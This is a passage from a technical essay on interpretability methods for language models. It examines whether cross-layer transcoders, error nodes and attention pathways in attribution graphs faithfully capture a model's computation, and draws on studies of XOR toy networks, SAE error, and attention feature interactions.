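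Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true (for example, a and c true, b and d false), and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding intermediate values.

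A per-layer transcoder also reproduced everything perfectly, but it had a second-layer feature that took e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does.

The CLT has every value right, including the intermediate ones, but its graph wrongly shows the answer coming straight from the inputs. When a and c are true and b and d are false, e and g are both 1. If e is then set to 0 between the two layers, the sum in the network falls from 2 to 1 and i becomes 0. According to the CLT, i should stay at 1 because it depends only on the inputs.

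This error matters a great deal for the comparison with symbol systems. The network applies a rule to its intermediate results, answering true if both XORs are true. The CLT instead has a four-entry lookup table, so someone who trusted its graph would conclude that the network never uses its intermediate results.

### Why the penalty favors shortcuts

The CLT's sparsity penalty makes such shortcuts cheap, because it measures all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector. Suppose that two layers each need a contribution of length 1, and leave aside the tanh in the penalty. Two separate features cost 1 + 1 = 2. One feature that writes to both layers costs

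√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

For nine layers, the comparison is 9 against 3. Because the tanh levels off, writing to additional layers increases the penalty even less. Some transcoders instead cap the number of active features, so once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds no penalty.

Lookup tables have a drawback too, because they grow quickly. With ten XORs instead of two, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs would make the expression true, and the table would need an entry for each. A two-step network in the same style would need only 21 neurons. A CLT that ran out of features would have to learn a more compact solution, and the true steps might be the obvious one. But the largest CLTs have millions of features, and they need entries only for combinations common in their training data.

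Merging several layers in a row is reasonable if they merely add to the same feature, but it is a mistake if a later layer turns the earlier result into something new. One can tell the two cases apart by cutting the connection between the layers in the original model. Most of the behavior should survive if the later layer only adds to the feature, but it should break if that layer depends on the earlier result, as it does in the XOR network.

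For the analogy prompt about Copenhagen, the average path is 2.3 links in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph, partly because the CLT collapses near-identical Copenhagen features. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the interaction happens in the model, but they don't establish whether it does.

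### Signs of the problem in language models

If the penalty does favor shortcuts, CLTs for language models should have more active features in early layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. To test whether the first layer simply needs more active features, they also trained per-layer transcoders in nearly the same way, and those had similar numbers of active features at every layer.

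They then compared graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With the CLT, nearly all of the direct positive contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up fairly steadily across the layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2, because different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders.

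One prompt shows how much can depend on the choice of tool. The MIT License, a standard software license, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B can supply the last word. Both graphs contain features that promote "sell" and related words, but they explain the prediction differently:

- In the per-layer graph, these features work together with others that are active in lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. The model seems to apply general grammar, with a little memorization on top.
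- In the CLT's graph, the important features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The model seems to recite a memorized text.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT's graph, yet these features affect the model's output. Pushing them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a license the researchers made up. The features were also active in 11 of 20 new verb lists and in none of 20 control texts. This suggests that the general mechanism exists but doesn't prove that the model relies on it for the memorized license. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right in this case.

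Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for unfaithfulness in another way, using two public CLTs for small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in its own layer. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer links are unfaithful. I give it less weight than the other evidence because a real feature could be a combination of many neurons.

### Objections from readers

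When Lange and colleagues published their results online, some readers doubted that the results mattered. One argued that a wrong mechanism is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations, and asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the network's. Lange and colleagues replied that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, as two methods of multiplication do. The reader's objection is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to predict outputs, but it has less force here because a symbol system is defined by how it gets from one state to the next. Setting e to 0 is also a new situation of a kind, and the CLT's account gives the wrong answer there.

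Another reader observed that a single layer could compute the same expression. It could, but the network in question uses two. The reader also suspected that the license example showed only that one CLT had missed one feature. That is harder to answer, because the example is a single case.

As a fix, Lange and colleagues had suggested penalizing each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers would incur nine times the penalty of writing to one. Hansen, who had tried something like this while training CLTs for Qwen-3 models, saw little difference in how the active features were distributed over the layers. The shape of the penalty may therefore be only part of the explanation.

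### Known units in a real language model

The XOR network has only 16 possible inputs, far fewer than English text allows. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built an intermediate case, a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each position and sets the rest to zero, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. All 20 that the researchers sampled for close inspection had a recognizable role, such as responding to loud noises.

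They trained an SAE and a per-layer transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. Then they took each real neuron, found the most similar learned feature, and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| What the neuron writes, nearest transcoder feature | 0.709 |
| What the neuron writes, nearest SAE feature | 0.465 |
| What the neuron responds to, nearest transcoder feature | 0.564 |

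The transcoder clearly outperformed the SAE, also at other levels of sparsity and with two other training methods. This supports the decision to build graphs from transcoders. The transcoder's similarities are also well above chance, since the nearest of 8,192 random vectors in this model's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.24.

The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with an error of about 1 percent, but its features were very different from the real neurons. This was about as easy as a test could be, because the transcoder had the same design as the MLP and could in principle have copied it exactly. The averages may combine neurons that it recovered almost perfectly with others that it missed.

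The transcoder recovered what neurons write better than what they respond to. If we think of a feature as a rule, its condition is what it responds to and its action is what it writes, so the transcoder was less accurate about the condition. The usual interventions mainly test the action, as in the absolute-value example. A graph could therefore do well in those experiments and still be wrong about when its rules apply.

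*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests a CLT on GPT-2 small, an ordinary model whose mechanism for the task is partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress years before it, for a wide range of years. Goodfire found CLT features that were clearly relevant, but several did not follow this pattern. One mostly promoted numbers above 60, largely regardless of the year in the prompt. Another affected the answer only when the prompt's year was 11, and promoted numbers close to 11.

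Features like that last one look more like table entries than a general comparison. But Goodfire chose them using only the prompt with 1711, which may have favored features specific to 11. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test any CLTs, so it is still unknown how well CLTs recover known units in a language model.

### How much does matching every layer help?

Two calculators can agree on their answers and still work differently. A transcoder is more likely to share the model's mechanism because it has to match the model after every layer, not only at the end. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can sort a list, but if two programs have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably running the same one. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that matching every layer, along with training on varied text, reduces the problem of mismatched mechanisms.

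This reply works fairly well for per-layer transcoders. Each one has to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, using a single layer of features. Per-layer transcoders can't skip the second step of the XOR network, because only a second-layer feature can write the second layer's output. They can still get the mechanism within a layer wrong, as the datapoint feature shows, but one layer doesn't leave room for a very different algorithm.

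A CLT has to match every layer's output too, but it doesn't have to compute that output from the layer's input. A first-layer feature can supply the tenth layer's output. In the sorting analogy, a CLT can behave like a program that recognizes the list at the start and then copies out stored snapshots of each stage of the sort. Its memory would be right after every step even though it wasn't sorting. In the XOR network, the CLT matched both layers' outputs perfectly and still had the mechanism wrong.

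Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs and predict the model's outputs better than per-layer transcoders do, but per-layer transcoders are more reliable for judging how many steps the model takes.

### Whose rule is it?

A rule that someone reads off an attribution graph may describe the stand-in and not the transformer. This risk is greater when the graph leaves out a step than when it shows one, because CLTs tend to remove steps. In Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, the path through Texas is more credible because it appears despite this bias. Experiments without sparse features also found a middle step in a similar task, though in another model. The same graph has a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The model may well have memorized that answer, but a CLT would also tend to produce a shortcut if it hadn't.

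Rules that look like table entries, including the step from 6 and 9 to a sum that ends in 5, deserve similar caution. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues consider such a description of addition accurate in a sense, but think it misses important structure. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add many different pairs. If so, the model has one general method of addition, and the separate rule for 6 and 9 exists only in the transcoder.

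## What do the error nodes imply?

Even if every feature in a graph described a real part of the model, the features might not be enough to explain the model's later computation. Error nodes contain whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so they are the natural place to test closure, the requirement that the next features follow from the current ones without any lower-level information.

### What an error node holds

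An attribution graph has one error node for each MLP at each token position. Each error node holds a vector, the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP wrote (1.0, 0.4) and the transcoder predicted (0.8, 0.5), the error node holds (0.2, −0.1). The 0.2 adds what the features missed, and the −0.1 removes the excess in their prediction.

An error node has outgoing edges because its vector enters the residual stream along with the features' contributions, and later features respond to the sum. It has no incoming edges because researchers enter it as a constant and nothing in the graph computes it. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the transformer, the MLP computes the missing output from its input, as it does the rest of its output, so the missing output does have causes, but the graph doesn't show them.

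These constants are also why the local replacement model matches the original exactly. Write x₀ for the MLP's input on the chosen prompt and T for the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model computes

T(x) + [MLP(x₀) − T(x₀)]

When x is x₀, the transcoder terms cancel and leave MLP(x₀). The first MLP's output is exactly right, so the next layer receives the right input, and so on to the last layer. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that on any other input the term in brackets is out of date, because it was computed at x₀.

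Graphs can be built without error nodes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, so the only nodes in their graphs are tokens, features and possible next tokens. A classifier using the structure of these graphs detected faulty arithmetic steps better than any other method they tried. But the graphs describe the altered model, so the absence of error nodes doesn't mean that the original model's features are closed.

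### A feature that needs the error

The formula for a computation that isn't closed was next features = F(s, u). In the local replacement model, s stands for the features and tokens active so far, and u for the error vectors. Rules over features alone can only give F(s, 0), so they are incomplete by

gap = F(s, u) − F(s, 0)

If the gap is small on nearly every prompt, the features are nearly closed. The gap can be large even when the error is small, because features have thresholds. Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives input from one earlier feature and one error node:

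| Prompt | Input from the feature | Input from the error node | Target's activation | Activation without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

On prompt 1, the error supplies only about a quarter of the input, but the target is inactive without it. On prompt 3, the same error only makes the target somewhat more active. The main problem for closure comes from prompts 1 and 2. The earlier feature is equally active on both, but the target is active only on prompt 1, so no rule that mentions only features can predict the target correctly on both.

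There is a possible reply to this. The error might itself follow from the features by some rule G that nobody has written down yet. In that case

next features = F(s, G(s))

and the features would be closed after all. Whether such a rule exists is an empirical question, and there is some evidence on it for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How large the errors are

The largest cross-layer transcoders have reconstruction errors of 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. These figures are probably the error's squared length as a percentage of the MLP output's squared length, as such figures usually are. If so, the typical error vector is about a third as long as the MLP's output in the 18-layer model (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) and nearly half as long in Haiku (√0.217 ≈ 0.47).

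We can't tell how much an error matters from its size. Shi and colleagues describe two results that show why. Braun and colleagues found that the direction along which one model's activations varied most had no effect on the output anywhere after the first token, although an ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's representations of concepts into a small part, with 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced one concept's small part with another's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder did this in only 5 percent. An error of 20 percent could therefore be almost harmless, or it could contain most of what the model uses.

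The full replacement model is a more direct test because it runs without the errors added back. Its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. If the features formed a closed set, the match should be close to 100 percent.

The test is harsh, though, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. When the model gives two words similar probabilities, a slight error can reverse their order. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so the transcoders receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Some of the mismatches therefore reflect the transcoders' fragility rather than information missing from the features.

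### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They use two scores:

- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for nodes that have more influence on the output.
- **Replacement** is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features.

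Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. That feature gets 75 percent of its input from tokens and 25 percent from another error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

replacement = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

The replacement score is lower than completeness because it compounds the losses at each step of a path. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, completeness is 0.80 for a path of any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

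A completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 both come from a single example, in which the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". They are often quoted as if they were averages for the method. Shi and colleagues, for example, list 0.61 as the score of the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder (CLT). With per-layer transcoders, the "Examiner interviews" prompt has a completeness of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

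Ameisen and colleagues averaged the scores over 260 passages of ordinary text. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores the most. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

The CLT's advantage may be partly an illusion. In the "telephone" example, it hardly improves completeness but greatly improves the replacement score, as one would expect if its paths are simply shorter. A CLT that skips a step the model takes would also raise its replacement score by shortening paths.

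Neither score measures the gap in the closure formula. On prompt 1 in the example above, features supply 74 percent of the target's input, but the target would be off without the other 26 percent.

### Taking the errors out

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated both the features and the SAEs' errors as nodes. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. They then removed errors from the model on a subject-verb agreement task, in which the word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does" and not "do".

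They then kept a chosen set of nodes, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (score with the chosen nodes − score with none) / (score of the full model − score with none)

Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the preference. But Marks and colleagues found that also removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any number of features could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

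The milder result is more relevant to attribution graphs. An SAE on the residual stream replaces the model's whole state at that point, so removing its error deletes information that may have no other way to reach the output. A transcoder's error is only in the output of one MLP, so removing it leaves everything else in the residual stream at that point intact.

In the same experiments, removing just a few features eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error left in place. In this model, then, both the features and the errors were necessary to do the task properly.

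On some prompts, the features explain almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request for a password-stealing macro, even though the request was disguised with scrambled letters and random capitals. Features related to refusal were active just before the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

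Text like this is very unusual, so the transcoder was likely to predict the MLPs' outputs badly. But the model still handled the text well enough to refuse. The available features didn't express the information it used on those words.

### Missing features, other structure or noise

There are three main explanations for the errors, and they make different predictions about what happens as dictionaries grow:

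| What the error consists of | As dictionaries grow | What is left over | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | It shrinks toward zero | More features of the usual kind | Large where those features matter |
| Structure not made of sparse features | It levels off, or takes ever more features to reduce | Something patterned, but hard to split into features | Large where that structure matters |
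| Noise | It levels off | Nothing with a pattern | Small, and unrelated to the task |

Only the last of these would leave the features closed in the way an ordinary computer is. If the errors are missing features, today's dictionaries aren't closed, but a larger one could be. If they are some other structure, larger dictionaries may never be enough.

Researchers call the unexplained part of a model's activations "dark matter". The most detailed study of it, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), examined SAEs for three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Error nodes come from transcoders, not SAEs, so the findings apply to them only by analogy.

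A feature that the SAE hasn't learned is still a direction in the activation, so a linear map should be able to recover much of it. Engels and colleagues therefore found the linear map that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation. They call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the error, depending on the SAE.

### What larger dictionaries fix

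Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if part of that error consists of features not yet learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features was fixed. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total as

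unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

This works out to about 31 percent for 16,000 features, 22 percent for a million and 19 percent for a billion. A billion features is far beyond anything in the study. Shi and colleagues also caution that an extrapolated floor doesn't prove that no method could get below it.

Missing features therefore explain part of the error. Ameisen and colleagues also attribute their error nodes partly to dictionaries that are too small to cover every concept, and Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better. But if the curve is even roughly right, larger dictionaries of the same kind won't remove the rest of the error.

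### Why the rest is probably not noise

A floor in the error could be due to noise. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues also found a floor, and that they compared SAEs trained on a language model's activations with SAEs trained on random numbers. Their fitted exponents imply that ten times as many features would reduce the error by about 45 percent for the activations but only 9 percent for the random numbers. Error from a noisy component in the activations would therefore shrink so slowly that it would look much like a floor.

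In other ways, though, SAE error doesn't behave like noise. It depends on the text and recurs identically whenever the model processes the same text in the same way, whereas a flipped bit in a computer is rare and unrelated to the program. Engels and colleagues could predict 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length from the activation. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

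The errors affect the output too. Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which made the model's predictions worse, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If later layers ignored the nonlinear error, restoring it should have made no difference. But restoring any part of an activation may help the model simply by making the activation more normal.

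Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction does more harm than a random change of the same size. Later researchers found no such difference when they compared the replacement with a change in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors therefore seem to lie in directions the model is sensitive to, which we wouldn't expect of random noise, but they aren't unusually harmful.

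### Structure that sparse features miss

Activations may have a dense component, which uses many dimensions at once. An SAE with 60 active features can cover at most 60 of the thousands of dimensions on a given token, so it has to leave most of that component in the error. This would explain why the nonlinear error hardly changes when a dictionary gets wider but falls when more features can be active at a time.

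The error may also come from curved structure. Some models represent the days of the week around a circle. A dictionary can approximate a circle by using separate features for short stretches of it, and the error shrinks as features are added. Shi and colleagues point out that curves alone therefore don't imply a minimum error. But as such a dictionary grew, it would split one simple structure into a long list of features.

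To test whether nonlinear error contains ordinary features, Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The nonlinear-error SAE left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear-error SAE, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the direction expected if nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features, but they are small.

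A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error. The choice of active features is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

Some of the nonlinear error may not correspond to anything in the model. If an SAE activates a feature that the model doesn't have, the error must contain whatever cancels it. Transcoders can also activate such features, so an error node may partly consist of corrections to the transcoder's mistakes. A large error is therefore evidence against a particular dictionary, and the model might still be closed over some other set of features.

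### Can earlier features predict the error?

Engels and colleagues also came close to testing for the rule G, which would determine the errors from the features. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they tried to predict the SAE's error from SAE reconstructions of the attention output, the MLP output and the previous layer's residual stream, which feed into that layer's activations. A linear map from any one of these reconstructions explained only 6 to 10 percent of the error.

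The reconstruction at the same layer predicted half of the nonlinear error, but partly because the error is calculated from that reconstruction. The experiment covers one layer and one size of SAE, and a more complicated rule might predict more of the error. So far, nobody has found a rule that predicts most of the error from earlier features.

Today's features are therefore not closed. Every MLP has an error at every token, so departures from closure are much more frequent than hardware faults in a computer. Researchers could remove the error by allowing more features to be active, since a dictionary can reproduce any vector exactly with as many independent active features as the vector has dimensions. But the features would no longer be sparse, and there would be little reason to expect them to be readable.

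## What do the residual and attention pathways between features imply?

Even if transcoders made no errors, their features would leave out part of what a transformer does, because transcoders replace only the MLPs. The residual stream and attention heads still carry information between features, and an attribution graph represents all of this in its edges. Little is lost if these pathways only carry information, but if they also change it or determine where it goes, some steps of the computation have no feature to represent them.

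### The routes inside an edge

An edge adds up many routes, and Ameisen and colleagues break each route into steps, one per layer. In a residual step, the vector stays at its position and doesn't change. In an attention step, a head moves the vector to a later position or keeps it at the same one. It multiplies the vector by the attention weight between the two positions and by the head's OV matrix, which is the same on every prompt.

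If R is the product of the steps along one route, then

edge = a × Σ e · (R d)

where the sum runs over all routes, a is the source's activation, d its decoder vector and e the target's encoder vector.

In a simple example, the residual stream has only one dimension, so each step multiplies by a single number. The source is at the first token and the target is at the second, with two layers between them and one head in each layer. The first head's OV matrix multiplies by 0.5 and the second head's by 1. The first head attends from the second token with a weight of 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the second. The second head's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The first token can attend only to itself.

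| Route | First layer | Second layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, then move | 1 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Move, then stay | 0.8 × 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Go through the head without moving, then move | 1 × 0.5 | 0.6 × 1 | 0.30 |
| Move, then go through the head without moving | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | 1.46 |

If the source has an activation of 2, and d and e are both 1, the edge is 2.92, and the graph shows only that number. All four routes depend on the attention pattern. Only a route made entirely of residual steps has a fixed strength (the virtual weight), and it can only connect features at the same position.

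A real model has too many routes to list. With 12 heads per layer, even a route that never leaves its position has 13 options at each layer (any of the heads or the residual connection), which makes 13¹⁰ routes over ten layers, or about 138 billion. The backward pass correctly sums the contributions of all these routes but doesn't show which ones mattered.

### Edges that go straight to the output

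Some edges run directly from a token or an early feature to the output, as in the graph for "DAG". When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path runs from features for Jordan through features for discussions of basketball to the output. The Jordan features also have a direct edge to "basketball", as do features for "sport".

"Jordan" comes earlier in the sentence than the position where the model answers, so that edge must involve at least one attention head. The Jordan features might write something about basketball into the residual stream, and a head might then move it unchanged to the last position. Or the features might write only that this is Michael Jordan, and the head's OV matrix might map the player to the sport. The step from player to sport happens in the features in the first case and inside the edge in the second, but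 the edge could have the same strength either way.

### Storage or computation

The pathways between features may only store values, as a computer's register holds a number unchanged until a later instruction reads it. A description of the transformer's computation could then leave the pathways out, just as a description of a program can leave out the register's wiring. But the pathways may instead perform computation that no feature represents, in which case the rules over features miss some of the steps.

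Residual steps alone fit the first reading, since they can't change anything. The stream may also store a great deal. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. A model may therefore have room to store more features than it could compute with at once.

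Attention steps can do more, but only up to a limit. When the attention pattern is fixed, a head's effect is linear, so its response to two features together is the sum of its responses to each. It can rewrite "small" as "large", but it can't write something only when features A and B are both present. That requires a threshold, such as the one in a transcoder feature, or a change in the attention pattern. A fixed route can therefore hide at most a simple rewriting of one thing into another.

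Attention seems to rewrite one feature into another in some cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand" (in French, the opposite of "small" is "big"). In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for "small" have edges to features for "large", with nothing in between that explains the change. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a limited set of attention heads carries these edges, and that features for "opposite" help determine where those heads attend. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model switched to French words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". This looks like a rule being applied, with the "opposite" features as its condition, but no feature represents the step from "small" to "large".

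Three tests could distinguish storage from computation in other cases. The first is to split an edge by attention head and compare each OV matrix's input with its output. If the vector keeps its direction, it was stored. The second is to look for features partway along the route. If they represent the same concept from start to finish, the route only stored it. The third is to replace the vector partway with one that another feature would have written. If the route is storage, the output should change as though the other feature had been active from the start.

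A linear route also carries any part of the residual stream that the features don't capture. If the stream is the sum of the features' contributions and an error, the head transforms both and adds the results. So the route passes an existing failure of closure on to later positions and layers, but doesn't create a new one.

### A linear shortcut around the features

MLPs may also do some work that needs no features. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a plain linear map to an ordinary transcoder:

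f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

As before, TopK keeps only the strongest features. The matrix S acts on the entire input without using features or a sparsity penalty, so it isn't limited to the few directions that the active features cover.

Adding the linear map made the transcoder more accurate without making its features harder to interpret. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, replacing the original computation with an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23 percent, while a skip transcoder raised it by only 0.73 percent. A language model given a description of each feature correctly judged which texts activated it 80.9 percent of the time for the skip transcoder and 78.7 percent for the ordinary one.

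That suggests that a good part of an MLP's work is close to linear. S maintains storage if it mostly strengthens what is already in the stream, and computes if it turns some directions into others. Paulo and colleagues left its effect on particular directions for later work. They also point out that adding the identity matrix to S turns a skip transcoder for an MLP into one for the whole residual stream. The residual connection and the linear part of the MLP are therefore the same kind of operation, with no sharp boundary between them.

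Skip transcoders have been less successful in attribution graphs. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 but generally didn't improve the replacement score, the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone. They suspect that the linear map carries errors from earlier layers forward and amplifies them. Also, everything S gets right counts toward lowering the reconstruction error, but only the part of its input that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, skip connections helped overall, though not as much as cross-layer transcoders.

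A skip connection passes a feature's contribution on through later MLPs, so the feature in effect writes to many layers, like one in a cross-layer transcoder. If cross-layer transcoders do well because MLPs are partly linear, then skip transcoders should do about as well. They don't, and Lindsey and colleagues list the reason as an open question. But when they added a skip connection to a cross-layer transcoder whose features share their decoder vectors, it matched ordinary cross-layer transcoders of similar size. MLPs probably do some linear work, but it isn't clear how much of that work is storage.

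### What moved, but not why

An attribution graph leaves a much bigger gap by treating the attention pattern as fixed, because it starts from the finished attention weights and omits how they were computed. To compute them, a head gives each available position a score, the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because the score multiplies one position's vector by another's, it can depend on how the two relate, for example on whether they represent the same word. The production-system transformer used this scoring step to check the conditions of its rules.

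Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example of what this misses. The next word in "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should be "Sally". Haiku's graph has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges trace the output to the earlier "Sally", but they don't show why the model picked that word over the others in the passage. The usual account is that a head attends to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word. Even a two-layer transformer with no MLPs can do this, and researchers could already show how with older methods.

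The gap is larger in a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers "B" when asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945 over the other years. Further investigation revealed three features that seem to be active on correct answers to such questions, and interventions showed that they matter a great deal.

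The missing information is like what a program trace would lose if it left out how the program chose its addresses. Suppose a program stores the three options at addresses 1, 2 and 3, works out which is right, and prints the letter at that address. The trace would show only that the program loaded the letter at address 2 and printed "B". This is accurate, but a program that always used address 2, or one that happened to pick it at random, would leave the same trace. The trace omits the step that solves the problem, which is working out that 2 is the right address.

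The standard interventions can't fill this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in those too. If the features for 1945 and 1865 were swapped in the local replacement model, the last position would still attend to option B. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They chose case studies in which attention was not the crux, so we can't learn much from those cases about how often it is. Many later graphs have the same gap. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the direct effects are exact but don't include a feature's influence on attention patterns.

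### Scoring pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues set out to fix this in July 2025. They began by splitting the vectors at both positions into features, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream. Because an attention score is one vector times a matrix times the other, it then splits into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ (dᵢ · M dⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the position that attends, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it may attend to, and the d's are the features' decoder vectors. The fixed matrix M combines the head's query and key weights. The terms add up exactly to the score.

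Here is an invented version of the multiple-choice question. At the last position, a feature for "answering a multiple-choice question" has an activation of 2, and there is a constant bias of 1. On 1945, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3. The head combines the first of these with "correct answer" at a strength of 0.5, and the bias with "correct answer" at 0.4. The score for 1945 is then

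2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 × 0.4 = 4.2

If the other two years score 0, softmax gives 1945 about 97 percent of the attention. Moving the "correct answer" feature to 1776 would move the attention there too. The attention pattern can therefore be explained by a condition on features, namely which year has the "correct answer" feature.

Scores alone don't show what the attention was for, so Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributes to each edge. The astronomical number of routes is a problem here. They got around it by placing SAE features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer or involves a chain of heads. A head's contribution to an edge is then

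aₛ × aₜ × (vₜ · OV vₛ) × attention weight

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target and vₛ and vₜ their feature vectors. This has a cost. Without transcoders, the MLP steps are no longer linear, so an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried, such as a transcoder-like replacement for attention, accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

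### What the heads respond to

In the real multiple-choice case, the heads worked much as they did in the invented one. They tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and activated them on A or C, and the results supported the mechanism. They couldn't fully trace how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

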